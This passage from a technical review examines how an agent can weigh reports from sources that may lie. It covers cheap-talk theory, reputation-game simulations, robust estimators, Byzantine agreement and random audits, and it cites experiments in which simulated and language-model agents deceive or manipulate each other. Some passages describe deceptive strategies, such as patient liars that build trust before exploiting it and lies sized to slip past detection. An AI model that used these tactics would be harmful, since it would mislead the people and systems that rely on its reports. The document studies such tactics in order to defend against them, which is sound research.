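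This protection works only if A checks every report before raising the stakes and important questions can wait until B has earned enough trust. If a stranger is the first to report a fire, A can't first test the stranger on something less important. A can then reduce its possible loss only by limiting how much any one source's report can change its actions.

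## Inferring what a source wants

A could limit its loss more selectively if it knew which reports B would gain from falsifying, but B's record doesn't contain that information. The record shows how reliable B's past reports were, but B's honesty depends on its aims, and so on what it would do if a false report served them better than a true one. In Sobel's model of reputation, a friend and a patient enemy both tell the truth while the stakes are low enough, so A sees the same record from each. A can treat them differently only if it has a model of what B wants.

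### Competence and interest

A's model of B needs two hidden properties. One is B's competence $c$, which is how well B can observe the state $s$. The other is B's interest $m$, which is what B wants A to believe or do. The report $r$ depends on both, and on what is at stake, $k$:

$$P_A(r \mid s,c,m,k) = (1-d_{mk})\,P(r \mid s,c) + d_{mk}\,[\,r = r^*\,]$$

Here $r^*$ is the report that benefits B most, and the square bracket is 1 if B sends that report and 0 otherwise. $d_{mk}$ is the probability that B ignores what it has seen and sends $r^*$. This probability is always zero for an honest source, while for a self-interested one it is small when nothing is at stake and rises with the stakes.

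Suppose B is a roofing firm that inspects roofs for A. B gets the repair job if it reports "leaking" and nothing if it reports "sound". B also inspects some roofs that another firm will repair, so it has nothing at stake in those reports. A competent firm judges a roof correctly 95 percent of the time and an incompetent one 60 percent. A self-interested firm reports what it sees when nothing is at stake. When a job is at stake, it reports "leaking" 90 percent of the time whatever it sees, and reports what it sees the other 10 percent. A starts with a probability of one half that B is competent and a probability of one half that B is honest, and later learns whether each roof was leaking.

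| What A has learned about B | Probability that B is competent | Probability that B is honest | Odds contributed by B's next "leaking" report, with a job at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Ten true reports with nothing at stake | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 to 1 |
| One true "leaking" report that won B a job | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.5 to 1 |
| One true "sound" report that lost B a job | 0.61 | 0.91 | 3.3 to 1 |
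| One false "sound" report that lost B a job | 0.11 | 0.91 | 1.6 to 1 |
| One false "leaking" report that won B a job | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1.1 to 1 |

B's next self-serving report gains more credibility from one true report against B's interest than from ten true reports that didn't go against it. Those ten show that B is competent but not whether it is honest, because both kinds of firm would have sent them. Even after a thousand such reports, the odds in the last column would stay below 2.04 to 1. A receiver that only counted right and wrong reports, starting from one of each, would rank the two cases the other way, giving B odds of 11 to 1 after the ten reports and 2 to 1 after the single report against its interest.

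A roofing firm that wrongly calls a leaking roof sound has probably made an honest mistake, since it loses the money it would have made on the repair. Wrongly reporting a leak in a sound roof suggests dishonesty, because the firm would profit from the unneeded work. Both false reports would lower a learned precision by the same amount, even though they suggest different motives.

A patient, self-interested firm may also truthfully report "sound", giving up a small job in order to be recommended for a large one. If half of all self-interested firms would do that, the report raises the probability that B is honest only to 0.65. The report is strong evidence of honesty only when B gives up a lot compared with what it could later gain from A's trust.

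### What an unverifiable message can convey

The roofing example treats B's dishonesty as a fixed habit. But B may choose its report according to how A will interpret it, and A may know this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a message can convey in that case, if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it.

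In their main example, the state $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only B observes it. B sends a message, and A then chooses a number. A wants the number to equal $s$, while B wants it to equal $s + b$, and each loses the square of the number's distance from its own target. A knows $b$. If A took B's message at face value, B would report $s + b$. If A then subtracted $b$, B would add more. Exact reporting is therefore never an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does.

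In every equilibrium, B reveals only which of several intervals contains $s$, and A picks the midpoint of that interval. When $s$ is on the boundary between two intervals, B must be indifferent between their midpoints, or it would misreport nearby states. This condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. The intervals must fit between 0 and 1, so there can be $N$ of them only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

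| Difference in aims, $b$ | Largest number of intervals | A's mean squared error | A's precision after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0065 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 12 |

With $b = 0.1$, B can credibly reveal only whether $s$ is below or above 0.3. With $b$ at 0.25 or more, B's message carries no information, and A's precision stays at 12. B observes the state perfectly in every row, so the right weight for its message depends only on how far the two agents' aims differ.

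If A learned how much weight to give B's reports while their aims agreed, that weight will be too high once their aims diverge. Learning an offset doesn't solve the problem, because B can exaggerate more when A starts correcting for it. Subtracting 3 kilograms from a faulty bathroom scale's reading works only because the correction doesn't change the scale's error. There is also always an equilibrium in which A ignores B and B's messages are uninformative. A would then be correct to assign those messages a precision of zero, and would never see evidence against doing so.

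This result applies to a single message that the receiver can't check. If B reports repeatedly and the receiver can check those reports later, B may be more honest because it has a reputation to protect.

### Active-inference models of other agents

Several active-inference models already let an agent infer something hidden about another. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014) simulated a repeated investment game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 26 points. If the agent cooperated and its partner defected, the agent got 10 and the partner 42. The partner had a fixed hidden trait, either prosocial or antisocial. The agent started out considering the two equally likely and carried its updated belief from each round into the next.

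The simulated partner was antisocial, and the agent became confident of this after about 10 of the 32 rounds. From then on the agent cooperated less, though still fairly often because its preferences between outcomes were weak. The partner responded only to immediate payoffs, so it never hid that it was antisocial. A more patient partner could have made the agent confident that it was prosocial by cooperating for the first ten rounds. Neither player sent reports or deceived the other.

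Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, gave each agent a separate belief about every opponent's tendency to cooperate. Agents observe each other's moves but don't know each other's payoffs. They learn how each opponent tends to respond to their own moves. They also assume that opponents make the moves they intend, which the model expresses with an identity matrix from tendencies to actions. Again, the agents don't send reports or deceive each other, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave inferring opponents' preferences to future work.

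One simulation shows why preferences matter. Two agents played 500 rounds of Chicken, a game in which a player does best to yield if the opponent won't. One agent settled on defecting and the other on cooperating. The payoffs then changed to those of the Stag Hunt, in which both players do best if both cooperate. The defector expected its opponent to keep cooperating, as it had for so long, and began to cooperate too. But the opponent switched to defecting. It had cooperated because of the payoffs in Chicken, so its past behavior was a poor guide to what it would do under new ones. In this run, both agents eventually settled on cooperating.

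In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) let agents represent another agent's beliefs and goals separately from their own. The agents infer the other's beliefs from its behaviour and use them to plan, which helps them avoid collisions and redundant searching. The tasks are cooperative, and the agents can't lie to each other because they don't communicate explicitly. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, an agent also infers where its partner is from the partner's observed moves.

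Work on communication in active inference has tended to start from cooperation. *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* discusses an account by Vasil and colleagues in which communication serves to align people's mental states. That is a reasonable starting point for explaining how people understand each other, but a liar wants to change the listener's mental state without making it match the liar's own.

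### A game in which agents lie about each other

In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) let agents exchange reports and lie. They built the game on information theory, not active inference. Its agents update their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way but follow fixed strategies instead of planning by minimising expected free energy.

The agents talk only about how honest each of them is. In every round, each agent starts one conversation with another agent, and the two exchange opinions about a third agent or one of themselves. An honest statement gives the speaker's actual belief. To lie, the speaker guesses what the listener already believes and shifts that guess upwards for itself and its friends, or downwards for its enemies. A friend is an agent that has recently spoken better of the speaker than most others have.

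Each agent's trust in another consists of a count of honest statements and a count of lies, much like A's counts of B's right and wrong reports. When a statement arrives, the listener estimates the probability that it is honest. The listener should adopt the content of an honest statement and add one to the speaker's honest count, but discard the content of a lie and add one to the lie count. Because the listener is unsure whether the statement is honest, the exact Bayesian result is a mixture of both updates.

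The agents can't store that mixture. Suppose cyan tells black that red is a liar. Black should conclude that either cyan is lying or red is dishonest. But it keeps separate counts for each agent, so, like Olsson's agent, it loses the link between the two beliefs. It chooses the new counts that lose the least information.

#### How a listener judges a statement

Ordinary agents use four clues to judge whether a statement is a lie:

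- the speaker's reputation with the listener;
- a "blush", which gives away 10 percent of lies;
- a confession, meaning that the speaker describes itself as much less honest than the listener had believed;
- surprise, meaning how far the statement would move the listener's belief, compared with the median of its last ten surprises.

As with the roofing firm's costly report, the listener can be confident that a confession is honest, because a liar would have made itself look better. Surprise is a weaker clue because liars shape their statements to fit what the listener already believes. "Smart" agents therefore also check whether a statement looks more like the speaker's real opinion or a slightly altered version of the listener's.

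Enßlin and colleagues tested these defences with propaganda. An agent called red repeatedly told three isolated listeners that it was extremely honest. Their initial estimates of its honesty were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Listeners that ignored surprise quickly came to trust red. Among those that used surprise, the two with the lower estimates at first trusted red even less. But after five rounds, the outrageous claims had raised the median against which they judged surprise, so the same claims began to seem more credible. The listener that started out most sceptical was affected most, because the claims had surprised it most. Red's reputation fell again once its claims contained nothing new.

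Honest conversation gave the listeners some protection, but one of them lost the others' trust and ended up believing red more than it had in isolation. When that listener was smart, it recognised the propaganda and eventually convinced the other two.

#### Which lies worked

Enßlin and colleagues then ran 100 simulations for each of six strategies. Of the three agents, black was honest 97 percent of the time, cyan 80 percent, and red the least often. The paper gives red's honesty as 27 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Red lied in every statement under every strategy except the ordinary one.

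| Red's strategy | What red does | Red's average reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Lies often, with random partners and topics | 0.20 |
| Deceptive | Always lies | 0.40 |
| Clever | Always lies, and is smart about others' beliefs | about 0.40 |
| Manipulative | Clever, and flatters the least trusted agents | above 0.45 |
| Dominant | Clever, and praises itself to the most trusted agents | about 0.40 |
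| Destructive | Clever, attacks its enemies and never blushes | 0.45 |

Lying all the time doubled red's average reputation, partly because red then never confessed. Modeling the others' beliefs better added almost nothing to that average. The manipulative strategy did best on average and made red the preferred friend of both other agents, which turned them into lasting enemies of each other. The dominant strategy was riskier. In about half the runs, the group's opinion of red stopped changing before it could rise, but red was ten times more likely than with the clever strategy to reach a reputation above 0.95. In groups of four or five, the special strategies gained less, and the destructive one had the highest average reputation.

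Black, the most honest agent, often had a poor reputation. Even when red was ordinary, black's reputation averaged only about 0.65 and clustered around 0.925 and 0.325. Black nearly always stated its real opinion, which often differed from what its listeners believed, whereas liars repeated something close to the listeners' own views. The agents also track only one hidden property for each speaker, so they cannot record that a speaker is honest but mistaken, and a sincere disagreement can look like a lie.

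Enßlin and colleagues chose the strategies and many of the rules ad hoc, and they describe their numerical results as possible scenarios, not proofs. The simulation shows that Bayesian updating and a model of other minds don't by themselves protect a group from a persistent liar. It can't show how the agents would perform if they had outside evidence, because blushes and confessions are the only direct signs of honesty they get from each other.

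### The costs of modelling motives

A model of motives grows quickly with the number of sources. If each of ten sources has one of four combinations of competence and interest, there are about a million joint combinations. A can keep 40 numbers instead by treating the sources separately, as the agents of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, but it then can't represent a secret agreement between two sources, or the conclusion that one of them must be lying. Beliefs about beliefs make the model larger still. Moutoussis and colleagues call this problem "explosive complexity", because A has to predict B, who is predicting A, and so on without a clear end. They note that people take only a few of these steps.

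A receiver that reasons only a few steps about a source's intentions can be fooled by a deceiver that reasons one step further. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes players in games of pure conflict as hiding their own intentions while trying to work out their opponent's. Suppose B wants A to open the empty one of two boxes. If A believes B, B names the empty box. If A has learned to do the opposite of what B says, B names the full one. Each level of reasoning loses to the next, and A is safe only if it ignores the report. The clever strategy's small advantage over the deceptive one suggests that deeper modelling doesn't always help a liar much, but in the game that compared these strategies, even the simplest liars tailored their lies to the listener.

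Suspicion can also make an agent stop consulting a useful source. Suppose the roofing firm is honest and reports five leaking roofs in a row, winning the job each time. A checks every roof and confirms the leaks, yet the probability it assigns to the firm being honest falls from 0.50 to 0.32, because a self-interested firm would have been more likely to send those five reports. If A can't check and believes that only one roof in five leaks, a single "leaking" report lowers the probability to 0.26. A may then stop asking and never learn that it was wrong. Moutoussis and colleagues mention a theory that people lean towards such suspicion because it reduces the risk of missing a real threat.

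Even justified suspicion can make A's estimates worse than the bias it guards against would. In Crawford and Sobel's example with $b = 0.1$, if A acts on whatever number B names, it ends up 0.1 too high, a squared error of 0.01. A strategic A has a mean squared error of 0.031, because its scepticism lets B convey only a rough interval. Taking B at its word remains better for A until $b$ reaches about 0.29, when A would do better to ignore B. A can benefit from taking B at its word only if it is right about how far B's aims differ from its own.

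## Whether learned precision can withstand false reports

A receiver that can't work out what its sources want has to fall back on the precision it has learned from their records. The argument that this is enough has five premises:

1. A false report causes a prediction error, because it differs from what A expected or later observes.
2. A sees the error.
3. Whatever A compares the report with is independent of the liar.
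4. The error lowers the precision that A assigns to the liar's reports.
5. The precision falls before the liar has done serious harm.

If all five are true, a liar destroys its own influence by lying, and A needs no other defence.

### Testing the premises

Lies no larger than ordinary noise add little prediction error. Suppose B's honest reports of a distance have a noise variance of 1, and B starts adding half a metre to each one. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, so the precision A learns for B falls only from 1 to 0.8. If A's prior has a precision of 0.25, B's report still gets 76 percent of the weight, compared with 80 percent before, so each lie shifts A's estimate by about three quarters of the added half metre.

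A doesn't see the error if the truth is never revealed. And A's standard of comparison isn't independent if colluders supply the other reports, or if A learned to interpret its own observations from the liar.

Even when A sees a discrepancy, it may blame its own eyes instead of a liar with a good record. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, A's eyesight is right 80 percent of the time, and A has learned that B is right 95 percent of the time. A sees correctly but B lies, so they disagree. A calculates the probability that its eyes are wrong and B is right as 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the probability of the reverse as 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Given the disagreement, A will be 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83 percent, sure that its own eyes are wrong.

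Finally, a source can report truthfully until it stands to gain more from a single lie than from keeping its reputation. The receiving agent then lowers the precision it assigns to that source's reports too late to avoid being misled.

The argument does work against a liar that acts alone, starts early, and tells large lies about things A can check for itself. A faulty sensor often behaves like this, but an adversary can choose the size and timing of its lies to avoid these conditions, so A needs defences that work even when the liar is careful.

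### Discounting wild reports

If A assumes normal noise, a report moves its estimate in proportion to the prediction error, so a bigger lie always does more damage. A can instead use a heavy-tailed likelihood, which allows for occasional wild errors. The usual choice is Student's t distribution. It treats each report as having its own precision, drawn from a Gamma distribution whose shape and rate both equal $\nu/2$. The number $\nu$ is called the degrees of freedom. Let $z$ be the gap between the report and A's estimate, in units of the source's usual noise. Updating the Gamma distribution on this one gap gives the report a weight of

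$$w = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}.$$

With 4 degrees of freedom, the shape and rate are both 2, like those of the neutral receiver that lowered its trust from 1 to 0.38 after an error of 3. But A now applies the lower precision to the suspicious report itself as well as to later ones.

| Gap $z$ | Weight | Pull on the estimate ($w \times z$) | Pull under normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
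| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 10 |

The pull is never greater than 1.25, however large the lie. When the receiver believed a distance was 10 metres, with precision 0.25, and gave reports a precision of 1, a report of 140 metres moved its belief to 114. With the heavy-tailed likelihood, the same report moves the most probable distance only to 10.15, while a plausible report of 14 metres still moves it to about 13.3.

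A liar who knows the rule will report 17 metres, which moves the estimate to 15, the furthest any single report can move it. The rule does not discount small, persistent lies at all, since it gives a report half a unit off slightly more than full weight. It does discount true but surprising reports. If the distance really is 140 metres, A would need about a hundred honest reports before it found 140 more probable than 10, partly because its prior still has normal tails and so gives a large change almost no probability.

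*Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Douven and Hegselmann, 2021) simulates agents that ignore opinions far from their own. Fifty truth-seekers estimated a number whose true value was 0.1. At each step, every truth-seeker averaged the opinions within 0.2 of its own and moved halfway from that average to the truth. The move toward the truth represented the effect of direct evidence. In some runs, 25 campaigners kept asserting a fixed false value. Douven and Hegselmann added up the truth-seekers' squared errors over 50 steps and averaged the totals over 1,000 runs.

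| Campaigners' claim | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| No campaigners | 15.8 |
| 0.3 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.7 | 15.8 |

Only the campaigners closest to the truth did any real damage. Once the truth-seekers agree with each other, their common opinion $x$ has to satisfy

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{50x + 25(0.3)}{75} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1),$$

which gives 0.15. The campaigners at 0.3 are then still within range, so the truth-seekers never get rid of the error of 0.05. Over 50 agents and 50 steps, that error adds 6.25 to the total, close to the observed increase of 5.7. Campaigners at 0.5 or 0.7 soon fall out of range and lose their influence.

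Douven and Hegselmann also let agents adjust how far an opinion could be from their own before they ignored it. Each agent copied the average tolerance of those it listened to. Campaigners listen to nobody, so listening to them made an agent more selective. This removed the damage from the subtle campaigners in the same setting, but in other settings it led more "free riders", agents who rely entirely on others' opinions, to side with the campaigners. Douven and Hegselmann decline to recommend it as a general defence.

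### A ceiling on any one source

A can also limit how much any one source contributes, whatever its record. Suppose A starts with odds of 1 to 99 for some claim and will act only if the claim's probability exceeds 0.9. If A allows each source to multiply the odds by at most 20, one source can raise the probability to 0.17, two can raise it to 0.80, and three can raise it to 0.99. A therefore acts only if at least three sources support the claim.

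The ceiling is the only one of these defences that directly addresses the patient liar. Even if B has told the truth a thousand times, its report can't count for more than 20 to 1. Together, $k$ liars can shift the log-odds by at most $k$ times the ceiling. A designer can therefore set the ceiling according to the stakes, by deciding how many sources must be corrupt before A takes a harmful action.

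Like the 4 to 1 cap on an overconfident source, the ceiling also limits the influence of honest witnesses. A won't evacuate if only one source has seen and reported a fire, even if that source is right 99.9 percent of the time. The ceiling fails if one agent can pose as several.

### Medians and trimmed means

When several sources report the same quantity, A can limit the liars' combined influence by pooling the reports with a median or a trimmed mean. Suppose four honest sources report 9.6, 9.8, 10.1 and 10.3 metres and three liars report 50. The mean is 27.1 metres, but the median is 10.3. As long as fewer than half of the reports are false, the median can't lie outside the range of the honest ones. The trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, has the same guarantee if the number dropped from each end is at least the number of liars.

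When everyone is honest, estimators that resist false reports are less precise than the mean. With many reports and normally distributed noise, the median has about 64 percent of the mean's precision. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest tenth of the reports keeps about 94 percent, but it withstands fewer false reports than the median does.

Liars can still bias the median even when it stays within the range of honest reports. If three of seven sources always report higher than all the honest ones, the median is always the highest honest report. With four honest sources, that is about one standard deviation above the truth on average. Once liars are in the majority, the median is no longer guaranteed to stay within the honest range. If three of five sources agree to report the same number, the median is that number.

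A plain median ignores everything A has learned about its sources. A weighted median can use the learned precisions, but it fails when liars hold half of the total weight, and a few sources with excellent records could hold that much. A ceiling helps here too. If no source can have more than a tenth of the weight, it takes at least five liars to reach half.

### Agreement among receivers

In a network, a liar can send different reports to different receivers. Suppose B tells A that an object is on the left and tells C that it is on the right. When A and C compare their beliefs, they find that they disagree, and each lowers its trust in the other even though both are honest.

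Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out in 1980 when honest agents can prevent such splits. Their problem later became known as Byzantine agreement, after a story about generals coordinating an attack when some of them are traitors. If $f$ agents may behave in any way, the honest ones can be sure to agree only if the group has at least $3f+1$ members.

Three agents are too few to cope with one liar. If B tells A "left" and C claims that B told it "right", A can't tell whether B sent two different reports or C is misquoting B. With a fourth agent, D, each receiver can compare what B told it with what the other two say B told them, and take the majority. A group of ten can cope with three liars in this way, whereas a single receiver taking the median of ten reports can cope with four.

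The result guarantees that honest agents end up with the same version of each report, and that if the sender was honest, this is the version it sent. The report can still be false. If B tells everyone "left" when the object is on the right, every honest agent will correctly record that B said "left". The procedure is still useful for learning precision, because all receivers judge B on the same record. The procedure requires a known list of members and messages that arrive within a known time. With unforgeable signatures, the group no longer needs $3f+1$ members, because C can't invent a report from B.

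### Checking a report directly

If A checks a report itself before acting, it doesn't have to rely on the number of honest sources. Suppose A is 94 percent sure that B's report is true and would lose 1,000 points by acting on a false one. The expected loss is 60 points, so a perfect check is worth up to 60 points even though B is probably honest. Such a check protects A from the first lie, which no weight learned from past reports can do.

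Random checks can also deter lying. If B gains $G$ from a lie that A believes and loses $P$ from a lie that A exposes, B expects to lose by lying once A checks with a probability above $G/(G+P)$. If $G$ is 100 and $P$ is 300, A has to check more than one report in four. B must not be able to predict which reports A will check, and A must check before it acts. If B can return under a new name, $P$ is close to zero and A has to check nearly every report.

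An active-inference agent has a built-in reason to check reports, because it counts expected information when choosing what to do. But this reason is weakest for the sources it trusts most. Suppose A's own look at a box is right 80 percent of the time. If A is undecided between two boxes, it expects to learn 0.28 bits from looking. If B's report has already made it 98 percent sure, it expects to learn only 0.023 bits. An agent that checked only to gain information would rarely check a source with an excellent record, so a patient liar could build such a record first and then exploit it. To guard against this, the agent's preferences must reflect what is at stake if the report is false, and its model must allow that B may be lying this time.

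### False testimony in a simulated settlement

Checks are useless if the receiver ignores the results. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) simulated a settlement in which five agents haul ore, draw water and do other jobs. A central ledger compares every attempted act with the state of the simulated world and blocks impossible ones. At a fixed moment, an outside source told all five agents about a batch of goods that had never existed. The conditions differed only in how much the agents trusted this source. The researchers ran each condition three times and counted the impossible acts that the agents attempted because of the false claim over a simulated week.

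| Trust in the source | What happened to the claim | Futile acts in each run |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | Entered beliefs with weight 0.6 | 961, 837, 877 |
| Trust check bypassed | Entered beliefs with weight 0.8 | 884, 992, 897 |
| −0.5 | Rejected | 0, 0, 0 |

This is good evidence that the trust setting caused the loss, because the claim and its timing were identical. But the experimenters assigned the trust, so the result doesn't show that agents can learn it. The agents received a reason with every refusal, but they weren't designed to use refusals when making decisions, so they kept acting on the same false claim all week.

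A learner could have stopped much sooner. Suppose an agent gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and knows that the ledger refuses one act in ten when the goods exist and every act when they don't. One refusal then lowers the probability to 0.29, and a second, if independent, lowers it to 0.04. The agent should also trust the source less, but only by as much as one false claim warrants, because all the refusals concern the same claim.

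The weight of 0.8 harmed the agents about as much as the weight of 0.6, because their rule for choosing actions ignored how strongly they held a belief. Calibrating precision finely makes no difference if an agent treats every report it accepts the same way.

The ledger rejected every futile act, so the false claim never changed the shared record. This is a useful last line of defence because it works even when an agent's beliefs are wrong. But the agents still wasted most of a week, and the ledger can only stop acts that someone other than the agent can judge.

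Distrust appeared harmless in the experiment only because the source provided no true claims to reject. The language model behind the source produced no claims in 266 ordinary consultations by trusting and distrusting agents, so Marsden and colleagues could not measure what the distrusting agents would have lost by rejecting true ones.

### Robots that report objects that aren't there

In *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested trust learned during the task. In their simulations, 5 to 20 robots moved around for 100 time steps and told their neighbours which objects they could see. Dishonest robots hid real objects and reported false ones, and several of them could support the same false object. No robot ever learned the truth, so the only evidence of who was trustworthy came from agreement and contradiction between robots. For example, if one robot reports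 an object and another is looking at the same place and doesn't see it, at least one of them is wrong.

The researchers' system, NeST-Bayes, feeds these agreements and contradictions to a neural network, which scores each robot and each reported object. The system adds the scores to running counts, much like A's counts of right and wrong reports, and accepts any robot or object whose average score is at least 0.5. The researchers compared it with three alternatives. One accepted every robot. Naïve Bayesian counted the same agreements and contradictions by fixed rules. MATE, an earlier system, updated trust by hand-designed rules.

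They also tested two kinds of adversary. The "normal" kind hid objects at random and reported every false object in its view. The "optimized" kind read its neighbours' latest reports and chose up to five manipulations per step, weighing the benefit of each lie against the number of neighbours who would contradict it. Cautious versions lied mainly where others seemed to agree, while aggressive ones accepted more contradictions. The table gives the percentage of accepted robots that were honest, averaged over 100 scenarios.

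| Adversaries | Accept all | Naïve Bayesian | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Optimized, cautious | 85.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Optimized, aggressive | 85.1 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 98.8 |
| Optimized, 40–50% of all robots | 62.1 | 73.8 | 58.9 | 89.1 |

Against cautious liars, learned trust in robots was hardly better than no trust model. These liars exploit the weakness in the first premise because they cause few visible errors. Yet NeST-Bayes still judged the objects well. Of the objects it accepted, 97.0 percent were real, compared with 88.3 percent when the robots accepted everything. So a receiver may be able to reject a careful liar's false claims without identifying the liar, provided it keeps its trust in each claim separate from its trust in the source.

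The neural network matters most when there are many liars. When liars made up 40 to 50 percent of the robots, Naïve Bayesian accepted 49 percent of the honest ones, compared with 86 percent for NeST-Bayes. In a more realistic warehouse simulation with three honest robots and two liars, the figures were 61 and 92 percent, respectively.

These results need some caution because the researchers trained the network on labelled simulations that included normal and aggressive adversaries, so its training had already covered most of these tactics. They also assumed that robots always report their own positions truthfully. A robot that no other robot can check keeps its starting score of 0.5, which is just enough for acceptance, so one that sends false reports could stay trusted by working out of the others' view. Wang and colleagues propose sending robots to verify doubtful reports as future work.

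### What distrust costs

A receiver could avoid every lie by ignoring everyone, so a defence also has to let honest reports through. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, measured how well defences did both in simulated groups of 64 agents, all connected to each other. The agents had to find out whether a new option was better than an old one that succeeded half the time. The new option's actual success rate was 50.1 percent. Agents who thought the new option was probably better tried it 64 times per step and reported the results. Some agents lied, reporting every success as a failure and every failure as a success.

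All the agents knew what share of the group was reliable, but not who the liars were. Trusting agents took all reports at face value, while sceptical agents discounted them according to that share. The researchers ran 500 simulations per setting. The table gives the percentage of groups that reached the right answer, among those that reached any answer.

| Share of liars | Trusting agents | Sceptical agents |
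|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | – |
| About a quarter | 87.2 | 97.6 |
| About half | 39.8 | 98.4 |
| About three quarters | 1.8 | 93.8 |

Scepticism hardly reduced accuracy even when most agents lied. Going by Ball and colleagues' own averages, sceptical groups were slower to reach the truth only when about three quarters of the agents were unreliable, although the paper concludes that they are typically slower. When half of the agents lied, the sceptical groups that found the truth took 808 steps on average, and the trusting ones took 2,123.

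The drawback of scepticism is clearer when unreliable agents report random results instead of lying. With three quarters of the agents doing this, 43 of the 500 sceptical groups had still not agreed after 20,000 steps, compared with 2 of the trusting groups. But among the groups that did agree, 30 percent of the trusting ones chose the wrong option, compared with 3 percent of the sceptical ones.

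The sceptical agents applied one discount to everybody, which works only if unreliable agents are common. In a larger simulation based on the email network of a European research institution, the researchers turned only the 10 best-connected of 1,005 agents into liars. The trusting agents' average confidence in the truth then typically took 2,000 steps to reach 0.7, up from 1,250. A discount based on the whole group's reliability would have been under 1 percent and made almost no difference. Agents would have needed a separate precision for each source to discount those ten.

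In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the rejection of harmful advice separately from the acceptance of good advice. They simulated 150 navigators and 100 adversaries in a simplified New York, all run by language models. The adversaries used conversation to steer navigators towards billboards, while other navigators gave helpful directions. No agent knew which side the others were on. The researchers retrained both sides over successive rounds, so the adversaries could adapt to the navigators.

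| Navigators' results (%) | Before training | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed harmful advice | 6.6 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| Followed good advice | 11.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| Reached their destination | 46.0 | 44.7 | 57.3 |
| Visited a billboard | 76.0 | 70.7 | 76.0 |

The navigators rejected more than 90 percent of harmful advice, but they also rejected 83 to 88 percent of good advice. They were 1.8 times as likely to follow good advice as harmful advice before training, and 2.8 times as likely in round 8. Training therefore made them slightly better at telling the two apart, but most of their resistance was a general reluctance to follow anyone. The measure may overstate this reluctance, because it counts any move other than the suggested one as a refusal, including moves an agent had already planned.

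Sinha and colleagues also found that 84.6 percent of the navigators who rejected the first malicious suggestion were later manipulated. They define manipulation as visiting a billboard, but about half of the navigators who never met an adversary also visited one. Navigators who met several adversaries visited a billboard 95 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for those who met an adversary once. Repeated pressure may explain the difference, but longer journeys also bring more adversaries and more billboards. Either way, an early refusal is a poor predictor of whether an agent will stay safe.

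### Adversaries that adapt

No published active-inference study appears to have tested a learned channel precision against adversaries that adapt to it, though one may exist, since related work is scattered across robotics, neuroscience and economics under different names. Each of the closest experiments lacks part of this test. The hostile partner simulated by Shah and Pashea follows a script and sends no reports. The liars simulated by Enßlin and colleagues never change their strategy, and their listeners aren't active-inference agents. The optimized robots respond to their neighbours' reports but not to how far others trust them. The adversaries in New York do adapt, but the navigators don't keep an explicit precision for each source.

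The theory is also at an early stage, and Schoeller and colleagues call their active-inference account of trust "somewhat hypothetical". A convincing test would let the liar estimate how much weight the receiver currently gives its reports and choose the size and timing of each lie. It would measure the receiver's losses until the liar is exposed and count the honest reports the receiver rejected.
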